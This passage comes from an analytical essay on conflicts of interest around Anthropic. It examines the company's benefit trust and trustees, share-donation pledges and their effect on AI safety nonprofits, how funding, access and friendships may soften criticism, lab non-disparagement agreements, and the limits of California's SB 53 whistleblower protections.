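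A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a failsafe for an experimental design and planned for the required majority to rise as the Trust gained power. In early October, the trust agreement, which presumably sets the exact thresholds, was still not public. Nor was a separate voting agreement, which loops notes might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. If the thresholds count general votes, the founders, with 50.1 per cent, could block any such change but not make one alone.

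Even clear legal powers might not be enough. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares the Trust with OpenAI's board, whose dismissal of Sam Altman lasted only four days. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left when he returned. Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a comparable test in public.

### Who the trustees are

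Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They own no shares in Anthropic, and the company pays them only for their service.

Effective altruists were well represented among the first trustees. Besides Christiano, the group included Zachary Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, one of the movement's main charities. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell has long supported. The fifth trustee was Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

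Only Shah remains. He now serves with Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). One place is vacant. The present group is harder to describe as an arm of effective altruism, but some safety-minded critics complain that the trustees who knew most about AI safety left and that nobody with similar expertise replaced them.

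Robinson's position was the most awkward. He became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and remained a trustee until January 2026, so for a time he both ran the movement's central organisation and helped to oversee Anthropic. Neither role gave him shares in the company. But if his staff at the centre had drafted a public statement accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety policy, his job there would have been to judge whether it was accurate and useful to the movement. As a trustee, he might have known confidential facts that made the accusation unfair or too mild, and he could not have shared them with his staff. Stopping the statement might have led them to suspect him of protecting Anthropic, while approving it might have made the company's leaders less frank with him.

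Much of this was a conflict of obligation, since he properly owed his judgement to both organisations. He also had ordinary secondary interests. The seat gave him access to the leaders of a very important company, and the centre he ran depends on donations, which Anthropic's staff may increasingly provide. He could have dealt with some of this by recusing himself and leaving the centre's decisions about Anthropic to someone else. That would have had a serious drawback, because the chief executive of the movement's central organisation could not have taken part in decisions on a subject that many of the movement's members cared about intensely.

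The evidence that Robinson used the Trust to serve the movement is weak. The directors whom the Trust appointed during his term included Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, neither of whom came from an effective altruist organisation. When he stepped down, Anthropic (2026) published a statement in which he said the company "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Departing trustees usually say kind things, so the praise is not evidence of bias, but members of the movement who read it should still bear in mind that he had helped oversee those leaders for more than two years.

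The clearest case of a trustee with a conflict of interest has little to do with effective altruism. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, was president of the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky went there. He replaced Robinson and Bahl on the Trust in January 2026, and in August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, even if he owns no shares. There is no evidence that Cuéllar hoped for one while he served, and when he joined the Trust he planned to go to Stanford that summer, which suggests that the offer came later. But Anthropic mentioned no waiting period when it announced the appointment. Without one, the promise that trustees have no financial stake in the company applies only while they serve.

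### The dispute over candour

Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was not an expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the terminology, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

These answers annoyed many effective altruists, and one of them posted a list of Anthropic's ties to the movement on its forum. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Askell was the 67th to sign, and her former husband is William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement. The list also included Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, the early investments by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and the three trustees with ties to the movement at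 the time. The author accepted that Anthropic's leaders need not call themselves effective altruists, but thought they could have said that many people at the company were motivated by the movement's principles. Because they hadn't, the author trusted them less to be honest when more was at stake.

Others in the discussion found the website for Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding, where the couple had written "We are both excited about effective altruism". Some thought it unfair to use a wedding page against her. Their opponents replied that someone helping to build such a powerful technology should expect questions when her public statements don't match what she has written elsewhere.

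Amodei's claim that she knew little about effective altruism is hard to believe, given her husband's career and her own words in 2017. She can say for herself whether she still identifies with it, and people do change their minds. Her view that the term is outdated is at least arguable, since many people who work on AI safety have stopped using it. But together, her answers would have given *Wired*'s readers the false impression that the company and the movement had little to do with each other.

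An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly defended the company. He would not have used the quoted words and found them misleading in isolation, but he said that a journalist who looks for the most damaging remarks can make almost anyone look bad. He considers Anthropic far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but not nearly as close as an effective altruist organisation. He added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people in the movement.

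That distinction between the staff and the company is reasonable. Employees can hold effective altruist ideas, and even join Anthropic because of them, without the movement being able to direct the company. The Centre for Effective Altruism cannot give Anthropic instructions, and the centre's chief executive no longer helps to choose Anthropic's directors. But a conflict of interest can exist even if the movement doesn't control the company. Karnofsky's household would lose money if Anthropic's shares fell, whether or not he and his wife call themselves effective altruists.

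## What changes when lab employees become the donors?

Daniela Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. About half of the company's employees take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds its own shares to the ones they donate. Until now, AI safety nonprofits have relied heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook. If the promised gifts arrive, many of these nonprofits will get part of their funding from people who build the technology they study.

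### The founders' pledge, the match and the fund

According to Pollard, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. That means they together own about $140 billion of shares and would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Even if they fulfill the pledge, they will still have a large personal interest in Anthropic's success.

The founders would lose little control by giving their shares away, because most of their votes come from the special share they hold jointly. Unless that share's terms require them to keep a minimum holding, they can donate their ordinary shares and still outvote the other shareholders.

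The terms of the match on employees' donations depend on when they joined. According to one employee, early staff get a three-to-one match on gifts of up to half their equity, and later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) also gives the three-to-one rate for early hires. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half take part, there will be more than 2,600 donors.

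Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N shares, which have no votes but generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). A charity that receives them can sell them but gets no say in how the company behaves. The match uses none of Anthropic's cash, but it dilutes the other shareholders because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for this giving.

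In October 2026 Anthropic announced a further source of money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to the fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent by which Anthropic's value rises above a set baseline.

If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, the fund's 5 per cent stake is worth $75 billion. Suppose that the baseline is also $1.5 trillion and that the company's value rises by half, to $2.25 trillion. If the board adds the extra 2 per cent, the fund will own 7 per cent, worth about $158 billion. Its holding would have more than doubled, so nonprofits that hope for its grants stand to gain proportionally more from Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder does.

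Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem it has already promised to spend $200 million on. It says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but that promise does not cover what the founders and employees do with their own money.

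### Which promises are binding?

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. An employee who puts shares into one gives up ownership and cannot take them back, but usually gets a tax deduction at once and can later recommend which nonprofits should receive the money. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The money must eventually go to charity, but US law sets no deadline for the recommendations, so it can stay in the account for years. During that time, any nonprofit might hope the donor will pick it.

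The founders' pledge is easier to break because it promises money to charity in general, so no particular charity could easily sue to enforce it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to give faster than earlier ones, because they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise.

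The Public Benefit Fund is the least settled of these commitments. Pollard still described it as a plan on 22 November, and every addition after the first 5 per cent is up to the board. Anthropic will set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright, not as an independent charity. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between forms of giving, but it also keeps the company in control of the money, so a nonprofit that took a grant from the fund would be taking money from a frontier lab.

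Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Newly listed companies usually forbid insiders to sell for a while, so that a flood of shares does not push the price down, and Anthropic is lifting its ban in stages. On the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to about 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More shares held by insiders and investors become available on 15 December, on three dates in January and February, and shortly after the company reports its annual results.

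These rules also allow a rough estimate of the staff's holdings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first release could not exceed 10 per cent of the group's restricted holdings. If 315 million shares were the full 10 per cent, the group would hold about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, worth about $260 billion at the listing price, before the cost of exercising any options. That is nearly twice what the founders own, so the choices of a few thousand employees and former employees could matter as much to charities as the founders' pledge.

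### What a fall in the share price would do

Suppose Priya, an early employee, owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and gives away half. On the terms the employee described, the company adds three times what she gives. Her colleague Ben, who joined later, also owns $10 million of shares. He gives away a quarter, and the company matches his gift one to one.

| | Employee gives | Company adds | Charities receive | Value if the share price halves |
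|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (early) | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Ben (later) | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

If the share price halves before the charities can sell, Priya loses $2.5 million on the shares she kept, and the charities lose $10 million. Their loss would be four times hers because the match quadrupled her gift.

Now suppose Maya's nonprofit, which tests AI models, hopes to receive a tenth of the money from Priya's gift. That would be $2 million at Anthropic's current share price, or $1 million if the price halved. The nonprofit owns no Anthropic shares and may never have dealt with the company, but the number of testers it can hire next year depends partly on how well Anthropic does. It has this financial interest in Anthropic before it receives any money, and can avoid the conflict only by deciding not to take such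 gifts.

A single report by Maya would probably not move the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Her nonprofit's more immediate worry is that the report will offend Priya, who could then give to another charity. Gifts from employees therefore give a nonprofit an interest in both the company's success and the donors' goodwill, and for a small nonprofit the goodwill probably matters more.

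The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so its value changes by about $1.35 billion for every dollar the share price moves. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on their second, which cut the pledge's value by about $31 billion.

### How much money might arrive?

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned charitable giving. Pollard calls this estimate "napkin math". In September, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the figure at about $40 billion a year, and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. That is about five times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's figure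 was a modelled projection that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

The two forecasts are close, but they do not confirm each other, because both depend on the valuations of the same few companies. Berger also has a stake in the subject, since he runs an organisation that aims to advise the new donors.

Much of the money in these forecasts may come from the OpenAI Foundation rather than Anthropic. AI Coachella Valley (2026), an anonymous briefing and a weak source, suggests that Ransohoff added the foundation's stake in OpenAI to the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff. The foundation owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

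The OpenAI Foundation's stake, at $220 billion, and the Anthropic founders' pledge, at $112 billion, total $332 billion. To give the forecast $37 billion a year, the owners would have to spend about 11 per cent of that total annually, roughly twice the rate that US law requires of private foundations. Gifts from Anthropic's employees and the company's match would lower the required rate by enlarging the pool. But the OpenAI Foundation has promised only to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which could be less than half of one per cent of its stake. Unless the foundation speeds up a great deal, giving will fall far short of the forecast.

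Donors may also struggle to find enough good projects. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific work, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, expects the young donors to give quickly because they can already see what AI is doing, though his company makes its money from charitable accounts.

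Even a small share of these sums would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If donors gave $40 billion a year and 5 per cent went to the field, it would receive $2 billion a year, enough for more than fifty grants the size of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood Research. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what investors think the labs are worth. That fairly describes the extra money, but existing work could continue if share prices fell, because older donors such as Moskovitz could still pay for it.

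### Is this like the FTX period?

Before FTX collapsed, many effective altruists had made plans around Sam Bankman-Fried's money. Some members of the movement recognised the same mood in 2026. One of them, who was leaving a job to start a charity, wrote on the movement's forum about the FTX period and remembered that almost anyone who sounded like an effective altruist could get a grant. The writer thought standards were slipping again as people waited for money from Anthropic.

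The author had been offered jobs that paid far more than necessary and had no clear benefit for the world, and felt steady pressure to move to San Francisco to be near influential people. Many acquaintances now seemed to spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. These are one person's impressions, and the author acknowledged their uncertainty. But they suggest that expected money can affect people before it arrives, because people choose their jobs, cities and friends with future donors in mind.

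Anthropic is a lawful business, as the author agreed. FTX took its customers' deposits, whereas Anthropic sells a product, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to the financial site SmartAsset. This is a good answer to the fear that charities will again hold stolen money, but it does less to answer the worry about dependence. Anthropic's shares lost about a fifth of their opening price in two days without any fraud, and a lawful company can still do things that its beneficiaries ought to criticise.

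Readers of the essay disagreed about whether money had changed anyone. One, who works on global health in Uganda, complained that members of the forum dislike any mention of conflicts of interest and tell people to stick to the substance of an argument. Another knew of few convincing cases of corruption. In his experience, safety researchers who went on to help make models more powerful had usually not worried much about extinction to begin with. A third replied that convincing evidence might be impossible to find, because intelligent people swayed by money would still give thoughtful reasons for what they did.

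It would be unfair to treat a change of mind as proof of corruption, but if the influence were hard to see, we would expect few proven cases anyway. This problem led the National Academies committee to judge people's circumstances instead of their motives.

### The argument that nobody chose it

Another contributor to the forum argued that nobody intended the arrangement. Effective altruists decided that AI was one of the most important problems, so some of them went to work for AI companies. The companies became very valuable and made their employees rich. The employees are now giving money to the causes that effective altruists recommend, including the organisations that assess AI companies. Each step is reasonable and most of the people involved are sincere, but those organisations now depend on money earned at the companies they assess.

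On this account, employees who believe in Anthropic's approach will prefer nonprofits whose work fits it, such as those that design tests for its safety policy, over groups that want to halt the company's work. Thousands of separate decisions could therefore leave the harshest critics short of money, even if no donor threatened them or meant to silence anyone. Another reader added that the process starts earlier, because people who think Anthropic should not exist rarely apply to work there.

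The contributor considered the objection that this is just a community paying for work it believes in. The contributor replied that a problem arises once recipients can no longer publish findings that would hurt the donors, even if the donors are behaving well and no such findings exist yet. Outsiders cannot observe this loss directly and can only watch what happens when a nonprofit has something damaging to publish.

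AI safety is especially prone to conflicts of interest because its results are hard to measure. Donors therefore rely on the opinions of experts, many of whom work for the labs or have friends there.

The contributor's essay makes testable predictions. If the worry is justified, within five years money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI should have grown more slowly than the rest. The worry was mistaken if more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and the field's findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. There is no baseline yet because the contributor had no figures for current funding. Slow growth would also be ambiguous, since donors might avoid a group because they think its campaigns don't work.

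### Would more donors make nonprofits more independent?

Many of the new donors may not be interested in AI safety. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand and has secured mobile phones for people who would need them to receive payments. Animal charities also expect more support. At least one of Anthropic's founders plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children, according to the Treasury secretary. Money for these causes creates few conflicts of interest over AI, because nobody relies on groups like GiveDirectly to judge whether a model is safe. However, even a small share of the new donations would make up much of the funding for AI safety.

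Defenders of the new money also argue that it could make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose wild animal charity hopes for gifts, expects medium-sized donors to become especially important. The argument is strong because a nonprofit with one funder may close if it loses that funder's approval. A nonprofit with twenty equal donors loses only 5 per cent of its income if it offends one of them. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may want to pay for criticism of their employer.

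Having twenty donors protects a charity less if they all work for Anthropic. They would all become poorer if its shares fell, and a report that angered one of them might well anger the others. Coefficient Giving's main donors gave their own Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit, so a charity that Coefficient Giving supports might not reduce its exposure to Anthropic by much if it added the company's employees as donors. Twenty donors from different industries would leave it considerably safer, as would money from governments or from older foundations that have recently begun to fund work on AI.

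## How could these ties discourage criticism?

A tie to a lab can reduce criticism in two ways. It can lead people to say less than they otherwise would, and it can affect who gets the grants and jobs that allow them to study the labs. Money, friendship and shared beliefs can each have both effects, mostly without anyone needing to make a threat.

### Influence and selection

A company can influence a field by choosing which scientists to fund, without changing any scientist's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which an industry funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, so their views and methods spread through the field even if each of them is honest.

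Suppose ten researchers apply for grants to study Anthropic's safety policy, and five of them think it is weak. A donor who likes the policy funds four of its admirers and one critic. Critics were half of the applicants but are only a fifth of the researchers who can now afford to do the work, even though nobody has changed their mind and every report will be sincere.

A grantee who says that no funder has ever pressured her may well be right, but her experience is evidence only about influence. Researchers would have to compare the applicants who got money with those who didn't to detect selection. The remedies also differ, because a funder's promise never to interfere with findings protects its grantees but doesn't help critics who never got a grant.

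### Grants and jobs

Current funding can discourage criticism by making grantees guess what their funder wants. Maya, the AI tester whose foundation owns shares in the company she assesses, needs that foundation to renew her grant each year. She and her colleagues can't be sure what its staff would like to read, so to be safe they skip a test that might embarrass the company, or move a bad result to an appendix. The foundation's staff might have welcomed the bad result, but they never hear of it.

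If nonprofits often soften their criticism for fear of losing funding, they should be mildest shortly before a grant comes up for renewal, and those with several years of funding in reserve should be blunter than those that depend on their next grant. The best evidence against this would be grantees that publish damaging findings about a company in which their funder has a stake and then get their grants renewed. Other grantees would see from these renewals that their fear was mistaken.

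The prospect of money gives more people a reason to hold back criticism than money already paid does. If a hundred researchers want five jobs at Anthropic, all of them have a reason not to annoy the people who do the hiring, though only the five who are hired will have a tie that anyone could look up. Charities that expect gifts from Anthropic's staff are in the same position, and people don't report jobs or gifts they only hope for on disclosure forms.

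If this account is right, young researchers looking for work would be more careful about criticizing labs than those with permanent posts, and people who have given up on working at a lab would become more outspoken. A lab can weaken the effect by hiring its critics. Anthropic hired Carlsmith, who said as he joined that the company might cause human extinction, but he was already too well known for his case to be typical.

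### Access to models and staff

Outsiders can study the models a lab sells to the public, but some of the most useful safety research requires more, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or frank conversations with staff. Only the lab can provide these, and it can stop without giving a reason. A researcher who wants continued access therefore has a motive to keep complaints private.

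Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that critical research on large technology companies is nearly impossible without access to systems the companies guard as trade secrets, so academics who want to do such work have to accept a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly object that the industry regulators might want to restrain also produces and controls most of the data on its effects.

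More donations can't end evaluators' dependence on labs for access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their cooperation for some of its work. If this dependence softens criticism, groups that work inside the labs would describe a given fault more gently than groups that test only public models, and they would become blunter if a lab shut them out. A difference in tone would be hard to interpret, however, because insiders may know of safeguards that outsiders can't see. If an evaluator published a damning report on one unreleased model and the lab still let it test the next, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the need for access discourages criticism.

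### Friends, housemates and spouses

Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers when his organisation made its grant to OpenAI. Friendships like these affect which arguments people hear. Someone who has dinner with Anthropic's staff learns their reasons for an unpopular decision, often in confidence, and probably spends less time with the people who object to it. Friendship also makes criticism more unpleasant, because accusing the company of misleading the public means accusing a friend. Hagendorff and Meding cite research in which even small gifts influenced doctors, and years of shared meals and favours could plausibly have a stronger effect.

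Marriage creates a financial tie as well as a personal one. If one spouse works for a lab and the other for a group that monitors it, their household loses money when the lab's shares fall, and a public accusation by one spouse may damage the other's career.

If friendship discourages criticism, people should find it easier to attack a company's policy than to accuse named individuals, and they should go easier on a lab where they have friends than on a similar lab where they know nobody. But friendship can also make criticism easier, because a friend can complain without seeming hostile and may be taken more seriously. If the people closest to Anthropic criticise it as specifically and harshly as strangers do, their friendships are doing little harm.

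### Shared beliefs and the fear of a worse rival

Many people who worry about AI think that somebody will build very powerful systems whatever any one company does, and that it is better to have a safety-minded company among the leaders. Anyone who believes this will sincerely have fewer objections to Anthropic. They may have formed the belief for reasons unrelated to money, although funders who share it may have helped decide who works in the field.

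The same belief can also lead people to keep quiet about a fault they do see, because they fear that publicising it would help a worse rival. Maya faced this conflict of obligation when she feared that a scandal would help a more reckless competitor. Her reasoning could be correct, but it depends on estimates that the rival really is worse and that publicity would help the rival more than it would push Anthropic to improve.

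Private remarks would help distinguish approval of Anthropic from fear of helping a rival as reasons for leniency. People who simply approve of Anthropic will defend it in private too, while those who fear helping a rival will complain privately to its staff or call on all the labs to do better without naming one. Both motives also imply that people with the same beliefs but no grants, shares or friends at stake will be just as lenient. If only those with something to lose were lenient, belief would be a poor explanation.

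### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts provide the clearest cases because they leave a written record. A confidentiality agreement stops a former employee from revealing a company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement stops her from criticising the company, even if she relies only on public facts.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred former employees from ever criticising the company. According to the passages quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) notes that equity is often more than half of what a technology worker earns.

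Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the agreement. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *OpenAI Exodus* puts the sum at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people would make that choice, and because the agreement was secret, the public could not know that a former employee had a financial reason to stay silent.

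OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of the first report. In a memo of 23 May, it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a statement in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

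The release had one exception, for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. OpenAI did not say who the exception applied to. One forum writer guessed that it was mainly the people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, two of the leading labs may have had a contractual reason not to criticize each other.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and should have. But Business Insider describes a leaked document from April 2023 that carries his signature and gave the company holding the staff's equity the power to take it back. He may have signed it without reading it closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a declaration accompanying a court brief by twelve former employees that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Markov worked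 for Anthropic by then, so he had his own interest in the dispute.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share that knowledge, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

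They asked the companies for four commitments. The first was to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and never to use vested equity to punish such criticism. The second was to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. The third was to let staff criticise the companies openly as long as trade secrets stay protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

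The public complaints that came with the letter were thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation when the letter came out: that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggests that the signatories' contracts may have prevented them from saying more. They may also have had nothing worse to tell. Outsiders could not know which, and that uncertainty is much of the harm such contracts do, because even the silence of people with no complaints stops being reassuring.

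### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks later, members of an online forum accused Anthropic of using similar agreements. One of its co-founders replied in July 2024 that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this.

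At least one former employee's agreement was clear. Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, published part of his in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. It required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. After further complaints, Anthropic said it was not denying that it had used secret agreements. One forum member thought the co-founder had probably not known about them.

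Nanda was also one of the thirteen signatories of the "right to warn" letter. He had publicly asked AI companies to give up such agreements while a contract with Anthropic forbade him to mention that he had signed one.

His account is fair to the company. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and the contract let him report crimes and make disclosures that British law protects. Anthropic released him from it when he asked. He then wrote that he was "broadly a fan" of Anthropic, and that his main worry was its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and intensify the race between the labs. So the agreement had hidden little in his case. But he had less reason to be angry than someone the company had dismissed. He also wrote that he would seriously consider going back to work there, and that prospect could still have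 discouraged him from criticising the company after the contract was cancelled.

OpenAI's clause was much more coercive than Anthropic's. OpenAI's staff stood to lose what they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth, while people who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost only the extra payment. A start-up founder in the discussion said he had been given severance templates by an investor's staff and by a law firm, and both included non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. This makes it likely that Anthropic copied a common form and did not set out to silence anyone. That defence is weaker for a company that asks people to trust it more than an ordinary start-up, and Anthropic could have acknowledged its own clauses in May, when OpenAI's were in the news.

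The episode also weakens the case for withholding criticism of a lab for fear of helping a worse rival. Anthropic had already begun to change its standard contracts, but it admitted to the old terms and released Nanda from his only under pressure from public complaints, many of them from people who share its worries about AI.

### What the law protects in 2026

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. It bars developers from adopting or enforcing a contract or policy that stops employees from reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*.

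Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes how narrow the protection is. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law. But only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear how many employees that includes. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few specified ways, such as a model's escape from human control. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a frontier lab, although the employee can also sue for damages.

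The law does not protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency. An Anthropic engineer who believed that the company had misdescribed its safeguards would be protected in telling the attorney general, but not in telling a newspaper. The law also does not cover contractors, outside evaluators or relatives, so it would not protect Maya. The Institute for Law & AI thinks leaving out relatives matters especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in the AI industry.

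Amendments to the bill removed its protection for contractors. A California Assembly analysis lists this change alongside a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and names Anthropic as a supporter of the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late changes narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection.

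The law may not cover every lab either. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI was also known to meet the revenue test for the stricter duties, which include providing an anonymous internal reporting channel. The institute did not name Anthropic, but it was relying on public information.

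AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws passed by New York and Illinois, but a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass one, and they cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were not a reason. She denies the accusation, but whoever is right, her former colleagues may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

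Where these laws don't protect them, employees depend on what their companies promise. The changes OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2024 were voluntary and did not end confidentiality agreements. Carlsmith, for example, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there.

Anthropic also lets staff anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 these reports went by default to one of the co-founders. An employee who distrusted him could report to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei handled the reports. A forum member objected that nobody would want to complain to her about her brother Dario, the chief executive. An Anthropic employee agreed that this might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest another director.

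### Evidence from medicine and computer science

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring whether funding is associated with favourable results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

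Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The reviewers found that common flaws in method, such as poor randomisation, did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse on most of these measures and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their results. Companies also have good reason to sponsor trials of products that already look promising, which may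 explain part of the gap.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent).

Review articles may be a closer parallel to work on AI policy, because their authors weigh other people's evidence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compares reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or did not disclose their funding. The difference is large, but four reviews are far too few to measure it reliably.

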